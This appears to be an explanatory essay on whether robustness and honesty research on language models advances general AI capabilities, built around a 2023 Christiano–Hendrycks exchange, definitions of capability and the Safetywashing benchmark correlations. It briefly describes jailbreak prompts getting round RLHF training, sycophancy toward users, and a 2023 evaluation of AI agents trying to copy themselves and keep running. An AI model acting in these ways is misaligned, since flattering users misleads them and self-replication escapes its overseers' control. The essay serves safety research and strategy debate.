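# Do robustness and honesty improvements in language models count as capability advances?

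## The 2023 exchange and the argument in numbered steps

In AI safety research, a capabilities externality is a side effect of safety work that advances general AI capabilities or hastens their arrival. General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning, planning and prediction, that help with many tasks. Researchers disagree about whether work on the robustness and honesty of language models has this side effect. A robust model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or through a deliberate attack. An honest model asserts only what the model itself represents as true.

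The disagreement matters to anyone deciding which safety problem to work on. For example, a researcher could spend two years training models to stop inventing legal citations. If the project works, lawyers file fewer false citations, and other safety researchers gain a technique they may need for more dangerous systems. The company that owns the model can also sell it to law firms that had turned it down. A researcher who thinks AI is already advancing too fast may see those sales as a harm, and must then decide whether the harm is large enough to justify picking a different project.

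### Language models, RLHF and timelines

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing. The network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the one that actually follows slightly more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The continuation can still be false, because this first stage distinguishes true statements from false ones only by how often each appears in the writing.

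A second stage turns the text predictor into something closer to an assistant. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those judgments to train a separate model that predicts which answers people will rate highly, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with this predictor. Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped the method, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about RLHF's weaknesses. Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), worked on RLHF at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he saw it as a basic solution the field had to build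 before it could make much progress on harder alignment problems.

The last stage is deployment, when the company offers the model through a chat page or sells access to other firms that build it into their products. Users make requests that the developers never tried, and some deliberately look for ways to make the model misbehave. A model that does well on average can still fail often enough, or confidently enough, that a firm has to check all of the model's output.

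Many safety researchers think that AI systems much more powerful than today's could escape human control, and some think human extinction could result. They also think that the methods for preventing this are immature, and slower AI progress would leave more time to develop them. Estimates of how long it will take until very powerful AI exists are called timelines. Research that shortens timelines leaves less time for all the other safety work. Some researchers add that AI systems may come to do much of AI research themselves, in which case each advance would speed up the next and leave very little time to notice problems and respond.

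### What Hendrycks and Christiano said

In January 2023, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Andy McKenzie posted excerpts on the discussion site LessWrong on 20 January, as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (McKenzie, 2023). Altman complained that people talk about capabilities and alignment as if they were separate directions, with bad researchers pursuing one and good researchers the other. He called them "almost the same thing" and said that progress on capabilities had made the systems safer and that safety work had helped capabilities.

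Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, answered in the comments under the transcript. He rejected the idea that making AI smarter makes it safer, arguing that what matters is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so replacing them sooner with strong ones does not reduce that risk. But he agreed with the more modest claim that much of the work that helps with safety, such as robustness and RLHF, also makes AI systems more useful and "arguably more 'capable'". Some people in the safety community conclude that such work does more harm than good, because they think delaying AI should come before everything else. Christiano thought this was a bad strategy because it gives up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption.

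Dan Hendrycks, of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied that safety researchers have plenty to work on that doesn't advance general capabilities. He said that most research on adversarial robustness, which tries to protect models against inputs designed to fool them, had no general capabilities externalities. He said the same of research on transparency, trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) and anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those the model met in training. He also said that honesty efforts "so far" had none. He judged this by whether the research raised what he called vanilla upstream accuracy, roughly the ordinary score of a general-purpose model on ordinary inputs.

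Hendrycks thought some alignment teams were doing real damage. His example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that an alignment team trained with RLHF to follow instructions. He argued that this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew many billions of dollars into efforts to build general AI.

Christiano agreed that some forms of robustness research have no such side effect. But he argued that the unreliability of machine learning systems blocks many applications, so any work that makes them more robust in actual use will make products more valuable. He disagreed "even more strongly" about honesty. He said that AI systems' tendency to confidently say false things was a major roadblock to many applications, singling out deployment by Google, so fixing it looked "huge from a commercial perspective". He expected this to hold generally,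 because a field makes much of its progress by solving problems that actually exist, and people will pay for the solutions.

Christiano then said that people seemed to be using "capabilities" to mean "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term". He called this a really fuzzy definition, and thought the case for avoiding externalities was especially weak when the word is used that way.

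Christiano blamed ChatGPT's release, not the research behind it. OpenAI had opened the product to the public at its own expense, and hype followed. Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational agent long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though its staff believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano wanted critics to object to labs generating hype for their own benefit, not to safety research that makes products viable.

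In his last reply, Hendrycks accepted the commercial point but denied that it settled anything: "I do not equate general capabilities with making something more valuable." He quoted an earlier text to show he had already recognized that a pure safety improvement could bring catastrophic risks forward, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that people view as safe. He considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought that a researcher who objects to anything that hastens these risks, however slightly, will end up objecting to far too much. For example, talking about the dangers of AI draws attention to AI, and perhaps investment, but he did not think anyone should keep quiet for that reason.

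Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and the execution of clear instructions, but not honesty, transparency or aversion to power. In computer vision, he said, the main measure of general capability is accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because a model's score on it correlates with its performance on many other tasks. Making a model more adversarially robust lowers that score. If robustness research had turned out to be the best way to raise it, capabilities researchers would have taken it up in large numbers, and Hendrycks thought safety researchers should then move on to other things.

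He distinguished honesty from truthfulness, which Christiano had not done. He wrote that truthfulness roughly combines accuracy (having correct beliefs about the world), calibration (reporting those beliefs with appropriate confidence) and honesty (reporting them as the model internally represents them). He classed accuracy as a capability goal and the other two as safety goals. He therefore thought that research on truthfulness as a whole had too many externalities, but that research on honesty alone could avoid them.

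The two men's standards differed in the same way when they discussed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Christiano thought its externalities were often far from zero, particularly when the work really helps explain what models are doing. Hendrycks answered that he could not name a single case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate. He later helped try to settle such questions by measurement in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of which safety benchmarks really measure progress in safety.

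### Two routes to the conclusion

Two arguments run through this exchange, and neither man wrote them out as premises. Both begin with research that makes a language model more robust or more honest. One of them goes straight to the word "capability":

- **D1.** A more robust or more honest model can do more than it could before. It copes with inputs that used to defeat it, or gives answers that people can rely on where they used to have to check.
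- **D2.** Being able to do more is a capability advance.
- **D3.** So research that makes models more robust or more honest produces capability advances.

The other goes by way of customers and investors:

- **M1.** Unreliability and confident falsehoods keep people from using language models for many tasks.
- **M2.** So research that reduces these faults makes the models worth more to those who buy, use or deploy them.
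- **M3.** The added commercial value brings money and effort into AI development, which speeds up general AI progress.
- **M4.** Faster general progress is harmful, because it leaves less time to make powerful systems safe.
- **M5.** So the speed-up counts against the research.

M5 says only that the research has a cost. Telling researchers to stay away from such work takes a further premise:

- **M6.** The harm done by the speed-up is greater than the good the research does for safety.

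The direct route (D1 to D3) depends on what a model can do and what the word "capability" covers, not on markets or dates. The money route (M1 to M6) does not require faults of honesty or robustness to be gaps in capability. Suppose developers train a medical chatbot to say "I don't know" where it used to guess, without adding to its medical knowledge. People may argue over whether it can now "do more", which is a dispute about D1 and D2. If a hospital that had refused to buy the chatbot now signs a contract, M2 holds for this chatbot regardless of how that dispute is resolved.

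Christiano asserts M1 and M2 outright. He puts little weight on the direct route. He says that practical robustness work will have "capabilities externalities", but adds that he means this in the sense of making products more valuable. Five days after the transcript appeared, he made a similar point about his own method, RLHF. He wrote that it does not seem to increase the kind of capabilities that bear directly on risk, and that it affects progress indirectly, by making systems more useful.

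He also accepts M3 and M5, qualifies M4, and rejects M6. He thinks the effect in M3 is small. His rough guess in the LessWrong thread was that safety researchers who ignored externalities altogether would speed up overall progress by less than one per cent. In line with M5, he treats acceleration as a real downside to subtract from the safety progress that a project makes. On M4, he argued in the RLHF post that if researchers hold back useful methods, people will underestimate what AI can do for longer, and progress will come faster and more abruptly once they find out. He expected this and similar effects to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

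Hendrycks rejects D2. He counts a gain in what a model can do as a capability advance only if it is a gain in the broad abilities on his list. The list excludes honesty and adversarial robustness but includes accuracy, so he would accept the direct route for research that makes models truthful by giving them more correct beliefs. He grants that safety has commercial value and that this could hasten dangerous AI, which commits him to some version of M2 and M3. Like Christiano, he considers the effect too small to justify giving up safety work.

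His complaint about InstructGPT is about money, but it is consistent with this. Following instructions and being helpful are both on his list of general capabilities, so he can object to the project as capabilities work and cite the billions as a further harm. He wants a strict policy under which researchers aim to keep general capabilities externalities minimal and measure whether they have succeeded, because competition and motivated reasoning make exceptions too easy to excuse. Christiano would rather weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project.

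So neither man defends the whole money route up to M6. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano's post on RLHF, comes closer. It argues that the downsides of safety work that advances capabilities are much greater than they may appear, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify such work. It also disputes the defence that advancing capabilities matters little when others would soon have done the same.

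## Definitions of capability, tried on hard cases

Premise D2, that being able to do more is a capability advance, is unclear because people who write about AI use at least six definitions of "capability". Most of the improvements that safety researchers make count as capability advances under some of these definitions but not others. InstructGPT, the project Hendrycks singled out as harmful, is a useful test case.

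### What InstructGPT changed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to prompts and ranked the model's own answers. They used about 13,000 prompts for training on sample answers and 33,000 for training on rankings. They built versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

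Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

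The new model was a much better product, but little of the improvement came from new knowledge. GPT-3 could already summarize code and answer questions about it, but users had to word their prompts more carefully. On some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, the new training made the model worse. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing in more of the original next-word training.

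### Market value and the 2022 list

Christiano suspected that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. By that definition, InstructGPT was a large advance. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters' preferences are a reasonable guide to what those customers wanted.

But the value of a product also depends on things outside the model. A company that promises to pay its customers' legal costs in copyright disputes makes its product more valuable, but nobody would call its AI more capable as a result. The definition also makes the direct route pointless. If "capability advance" means "increase in value", D3 means the same thing as M2, and we still need the rest of the money route to show that the increase does harm.

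Hendrycks preferred a list of general capabilities that he and Thomas Woodside drew up in 2022. Besides the abilities he mentioned to Christiano, the list included classification, data compression, optimization, research, sequential decision making, recursive self-improvement and access to the internet. They left it open by adding "or similar capabilities" and excluded specialized applications such as climate modelling.

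The entries "helpfulness", "informativeness" and "executing clear instructions" are awkward. They make InstructGPT a capability advance, as Hendrycks wants. He and Woodside argued that people who rate usefulness tend to prefer smarter models, so training on their ratings also improves general performance. But a legal assistant that no longer invents citations is also more helpful to a lawyer, and Hendrycks wants to keep honesty off the list. He could reply that "helpfulness" means only skill at the task. The list has no rule for separating that skill from honesty, so he needs another test, such as whether a change raises scores on many unrelated tasks.

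A later definition from Hendrycks makes the line harder to draw, because it counts avoiding hallucinations as part of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten areas taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. One area is the retrieval of stored knowledge, where 4 of the 10 points are for precision, including "the critical ability to avoid confabulation (hallucinations)". GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 4 out of 10 for retrieval as a whole, although GPT-5's total was 57 and GPT-4's was 27.

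Avoiding hallucination is therefore a cognitive ability under this definition, with a weight of 4 per cent. This partly fits Hendrycks's earlier view, because he always classed accuracy as a capability. But a model may also hallucinate by presenting a guess as knowledge, which he had treated as a fault of calibration or honesty. Training that corrects this fault could now raise the model's general intelligence score, depending on how the tester marks "I don't know".

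Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to tell safety researchers what to avoid advancing, while the 2025 group wanted to measure how far AI is from human cognition. Still, anyone who uses the 2022 list to show that reducing hallucinations does not advance general capabilities now has to explain which causes of hallucination they mean.

The 2025 scheme gives no points for most other safety properties, including candour and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Ordinary robustness counts slightly, because the image-recognition tests include distorted pictures. Speed is worth 10 points, more than twice as much as avoiding hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not measure economic value or directly predict automation.

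Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticized the scheme for testing each system only once, which means it can't reward consistency over time. Other researchers have made consistency part of the definition of capability.

### Succeeding when the model tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. Language models may not try to do anything in the human sense, so Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a condition about the best explanation of the model's output. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X across test questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The background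 conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model.

If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", an evaluator can test whether it was adding by changing 23 to 24 to see whether the answer changes, then replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" to see whether the answer stays the same. If the prompt had also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be right but would not change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

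Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF mostly changes how often a model tries to do things, not whether it would succeed if it tried. RLHF makes few updates compared with the original training, and its usual algorithms penalize large departures from the original model. Further training can easily undo its effects, and a well-chosen prompt can get around them. If a jailbreak still makes a chatbot write hate speech, the chatbot never lost the ability. A model behind a perfect content filter also keeps the ability, even though the combined system can't produce hate speech.

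On this account, InstructGPT added few abilities and mainly got GPT-3 to attempt what users asked for. This is hard to check, because a model counts as having an ability if it succeeds under even one favourable set of conditions. Raters preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A better prompt might have closed the gap, or GPT-3 might have lacked some ability. However many prompts a researcher tries, an untried one could work better.

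Harding and Sharadin treat reliability differently. A program that outputs random words will sometimes answer a question correctly, and they don't want to credit it with an ability, so they require success across a range of cases. Suppose a model always tries to reconcile a company's accounts and gets them right 60% of the time, and further training raises this to 99%. The model attempts the same thing as before but now reliably succeeds, so the training may have given it an ability it lacked. This supports the direct route. Harding and Sharadin don't specify how reliable a model has to be, and say the threshold depends on the ability. A single success at producing hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern.

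Their account has difficulty with models that never attempt a task. They consider a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to attempt any. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest that the account might be repaired by requiring that some action actually available to the model would lead to success.

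Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gives an example that raises the same difficulty in reverse. A house-cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust might throw out valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open the sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. No simple formula covers everything a householder cares about, so the designers need ways to give the robot the right goals without writing them out by hand. Alignment researchers are working on such methods. Until these methods exist, Garfinkel argued, nobody can build a robot that even looks as if it is trying to clean a house, and nobody would want to deploy the robots they can build.

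Before the alignment work, the robot never attempts what the householder means by cleaning. Harding and Sharadin's test therefore has no attempts to score and can't show whether the robot had the ability all along. A householder would say that the alignment researchers supplied it. In a case like this, the safety research and the capability advance are the same work. Garfinkel reportedly saw the overlap as good news, because it gives companies a strong incentive to solve some alignment problems before they deploy anything.

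### Succeeding often enough

Three technical papers from 2026 make stable performance part of the definition of capability, in different ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that a model solves a problem in a single attempt. It counts the model as incapable of solving the problem if that probability is below about 0.023, and counts the problem as feasible if it is at least 0.125. The upper threshold assumes a budget of eight attempts, since a success rate of one in eight then gives one correct answer on average.

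They use this definition to explain how a model can gain a capability without learning anything new. If a task has M steps, and the model gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself M times:

P(task) = p^M

If a model has a 0.3 chance of completing each of five steps, its chance of completing all five is about 0.0024, which makes it incapable of the task. If training raises the chance per step to 0.7, the chance of completing all five becomes about 0.168, which makes the task feasible. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, although the model could already perform every step some of the time.

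They tested the idea by training models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The training also made the models worse at some problems, because it rewarded average performance, which could improve even as particular skills declined.

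This definition supports the direct route for reliability most clearly, but only when an improvement crosses the threshold. Suppose a model's success rate per step rises from 95 to 99 per cent. On a five-step task, its overall success rate rises from 77 to 95 per cent. That could matter a lot to a buyer, but the task was already feasible, so the model has gained no capability. On a hundred-step task, the rate rises from 0.6 to 37 per cent, and the model does gain a capability. The threshold is also very low by everyday standards, since a payroll system that succeeded 17 per cent of the time would count as feasible even though it would be useless.

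Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as a measurable behaviour on which the model's average score stays well above a baseline, even after small changes to the wording of questions and prompts. Under this definition, every capability requires some robustness. The drawback is that almost any stable behaviour qualifies, including refusing jailbreaks, saying "I don't know" and ending every answer with an apology.

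They also distinguish latent capabilities, which researchers can bring out without training, from absent ones, which require training. In one experiment, they added a pattern of internal activity from a model with 14 billion parameters to a related model with 7 billion. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent without further training. Whether this is a capability advance depends on whether we count a model as already having its latent capabilities.

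Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions, so one failure is not enough to show that a capability is missing. Their own work shows that even a large fall in a test score may not be enough. After further training, one of their models lost almost half its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tests. It often gave the correct answer but kept writing, because a training fault had kept it from learning where to stop. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25 to 66. They concluded that the model's reasoning had never weakened, although users would have found it much less reliable before the fix.

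### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure how big an improvement is by comparing it with extra training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They find the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
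2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on a particular test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's extra training gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarization, and none on many other language tests. That training took about 0.31 per cent as much compute as the original training. They got the figure of 130 by comparing model sizes. On those three tests, the smallest InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3, which had taken about 130 times as much compute to train. They got 3,900 by multiplying a gain of 30 from the contractors'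 sample answers by a gain of 130 from RLHF. They warned that this result is too optimistic because it relies on human preferences, which are what RLHF optimizes. On the tests where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the same formula would give a gain below 1.

So the size of the advance depends on which test you choose, and safety tests can be especially misleading. Davidson and colleagues point out that a high gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves scores on the test. If larger models were just as easy to jailbreak as small ones, no amount of extra training compute would match even a modest defence, and the defence would appear to have an enormous gain. That would be a good reason to work on defences, since scaling alone wouldn't provide them, but it wouldn't show that the defence had made the model better at anything else.

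### Abilities that bear directly on catastrophe

A narrower definition counts only the capabilities that bear directly on catastrophic risk, the kind that Christiano thought RLHF did not increase. He didn't list them, but Davidson and colleagues cite a proposal that helps fill the gap. It would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it had bad goals. Its examples of such capabilities include gaining access to weapons and acquiring political influence.

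InstructGPT hardly counts as an advance by this standard, and neither does most work on reliability. A model that stops inventing citations or leaving lines off invoices is no closer to causing a catastrophe. The definition disfavours the direct route because the extra things a more reliable model can do are mostly harmless.

Long tasks are an exception. Davidson and colleagues describe an evaluation from 2023 that tested whether AI agents could copy themselves and keep themselves running. The agents could generally search a computer's files for a password, but none managed the harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. If small slips stopped them, training that removed the slips would have advanced a dangerous ability, regardless of what the researchers intended. The definition is also hard to keep narrow, because planning and persuasion are useful for ordinary work as well as for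 causing great harm.

### Six improvements compared

The table applies each definition to the same six changes. "Inference" means running a model after training. The first two changes do not alter the model, and training a model to abstain adds no knowledge.

| Change | Market value | 2022 list | Succeeds when it tries | Stable success | Compute-equivalent gain | Bears on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
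| Better chat interface | Yes | No, unless it counts as helpfulness | No | No | None | No |
| Cheaper inference | Yes | Yes, as efficiency | No | Only if it pays for more attempts | None directly | No |
| Training to abstain | Yes, if buyers want it | No | No, for answering questions | Yes, if any stable behaviour counts | Depends on the scoring | No |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Yes, if buyers want it | No | No | Yes, if any stable behaviour counts | None on ordinary tests | No |
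| Fewer slips on long tasks | Yes | Probably, as planning | Yes, if success becomes reliable | Yes, if it crosses the threshold | Yes, if larger models also slip less | Only on dangerous tasks |
| Larger model with more training | Usually | Yes | Yes, for tasks it newly masters | Yes, for tasks it newly masters | Yes, by construction | Probably |

Only the larger model comes close to a yes in every column. The chat interface shows that a product's effect on the world may have little to do with whether it meets a given definition of capability. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact largely to its release, but easier access alone would count as an advance under the market value definition and almost no other.

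Cheaper inference is hard to classify because it can make some problems feasible without changing the model. If the cost fell fourfold, a user could make 32 attempts for the price of eight, and by Wang and colleagues' reasoning the threshold would drop from 0.125 to about 0.031. Extra attempts can have a large effect. Davidson and colleagues report that a small version of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, beat a version that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, when the small one had a million tries at each problem and the large one had a thousand.

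Abstention and jailbreak resistance are hard to count as capabilities in themselves. They qualify if capability means stable success in the broadest sense, but then every dependable habit is a capability. Otherwise, the case for calling them capability advances rests mainly on their market value, so anyone who objects to this research has to argue from its commercial effects.

The direct route is strongest when a model makes fewer slips on long tasks. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, and Wang and colleagues set a minimum success rate, so under either definition a model can gain a capability just by failing less often. But these definitions also count adding two-digit numbers as a capability. They weren't meant to identify dangerous research, so a critic who uses them to establish D3 still has to show that the new capability does harm. Christiano's definition does identify danger,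 but it excludes most gains in reliability. Hendrycks's list falls between these, since it is meant to guide research but has no clear rule for borderline cases.

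## Whether safety scores rise with general ability

Hendrycks wants researchers to settle borderline cases by measurement. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked anyone who claims a safety improvement to report the changes in both the safety measure and an ordinary measure of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy.

### Moving along a trend line or shifting it

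Their example was anomaly detection, which here meant flagging unfamiliar images. They plotted image classifiers' ImageNet accuracy against their detection scores. The more accurate classifiers generally detected anomalies better, so the points lay along a rising line. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so guessing gets 50 per cent. Extending the line to perfect ImageNet accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88 per cent.

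Building a more accurate classifier moves a model along the line that relates accuracy to anomaly detection. Detection improves, but the model is no safer than general progress would have made it anyway. If a researcher improves detection without changing accuracy, the model rises above the line, and the whole line shifts upwards if other developers adopt the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted an example of each kind of method and concluded that anomaly detection can improve without substantial capabilities externalities.

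Some methods improve both safety and general capability. Suppose the line rises by 3 points of detection for every 10 points of accuracy, and a new method adds 10 points of accuracy and 8 of detection. The model ends up 5 points above the line, so the method has improved safety more than general progress would have, while also making the classifier considerably more capable. This meets Hendrycks and Mazeika's request that researchers improve the balance between safety and capability, but it doesn't meet Hendrycks's stricter policy of keeping general capabilities externalities minimal.

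### The capabilities score

Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to language models on a much larger scale. They worried about what they called safetywashing, or presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the result.

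They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. For 27 base models, which have been trained only to predict the next word, the score accounted for 78.3 per cent.

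Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by each safety score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which they call the capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are mostly unrelated. They flipped some scores so that higher always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

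| Safety test | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Inference questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other distortions | 65.5% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreak text found by an optimization algorithm | −28.4% |
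| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called a correlation below 40% low.

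The result for TruthfulQA fits what Hendrycks told Christiano, that research on truthfulness as a whole has too many externalities because it includes accuracy. The results gave less support to his claim about adversarial robustness. Jailbreak resistance didn't rise with general ability, but scores on ANLI and AdvGLUE did. Scores on the undistorted questions behind AdvGLUE had a 61.7% correlation with general ability, so adding the distortions hardly changed what the test measured. Image classifiers showed a similar split. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberately chosen pixel changes had a −41.8% correlation.

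Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which safety properties improve with general ability. They distrust, for example, the argument that robustness must be a capability because self-driving cars can't be deployed without it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The correlation between calibration and general ability can depend heavily on how calibration is scored. Ren and colleagues compared two common calibration measures with accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

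The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For the answer the model picks, Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. Let c be the model's stated confidence and p(c) the proportion of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Then:

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

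The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. Ren and colleagues call the other part refinement.

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence has a calibration error of (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 and a refinement term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent confidence also has a calibration error of 0, but its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The more accurate model therefore has a much better (lower) Brier score, although both are perfectly calibrated.

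A badly calibrated model can get a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one. If the more accurate model always stated 60 per cent confidence, its calibration error would be (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 and its Brier score would be 0.18, still better than the perfectly calibrated model's 0.24. A company could therefore improve its "calibration" by this measure just by training a more accurate model. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error instead.

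But refinement depends on more than accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but gives 90 per cent confidence on half the questions and 30 per cent on the rest, and its accuracy on each half matches its confidence. Its refinement term is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. It gets no more answers right than the model that always gives 60 per cent confidence, but its user knows which answers to check. RMS calibration error is 0 for both models, so the recommended measure does not capture an improvement that would matter for both safety and sales.

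Newer tests of hallucination combine different qualities in a similar way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26 per cent of the rest, for an index of about −6.

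Jackson and colleagues concluded that a model's overall intelligence score doesn't reliably predict how well it avoids hallucination. But *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard and found that the same index correlated positively with every other benchmark. These findings are compatible, because more capable models may know more facts, which raises the index, without being more willing to admit ignorance. Testing this would require looking at accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

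### What one method does to one model

Correlations across models are weak evidence about whether a particular piece of research advances general capabilities, which is the question that divides Hendrycks and Christiano. A correlation of 81.2% for TruthfulQA means that models with more general ability usually score higher on it, not that a method for raising TruthfulQA scores also raises general ability. InstructGPT is a partial counterexample, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that its extra training greatly improved one truthfulness score but didn't improve results on many other language tests.

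In the 2022 figure, anomaly detection rises with ImageNet accuracy, so a test based only on correlation would count against treating it as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless used it as their example of good safety research, because some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. *Safetywashing* didn't cover anomaly detection, on the grounds that it had no well-established benchmarks.

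A negative correlation between a safety score and general ability can also be misleading, because a method that raises the score may still improve general ability. In the 2024 data, sycophancy gets worse as general ability rises, but training a model to reason more carefully about whether the user is right might both reduce sycophancy and improve reasoning on other tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended the direct test, which is to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare the safety and general ability scores of the two versions. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a related check on benchmarks. Researchers change a model's simulated personality, and if its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays constant, the safety benchmark probably measures something besides competence.

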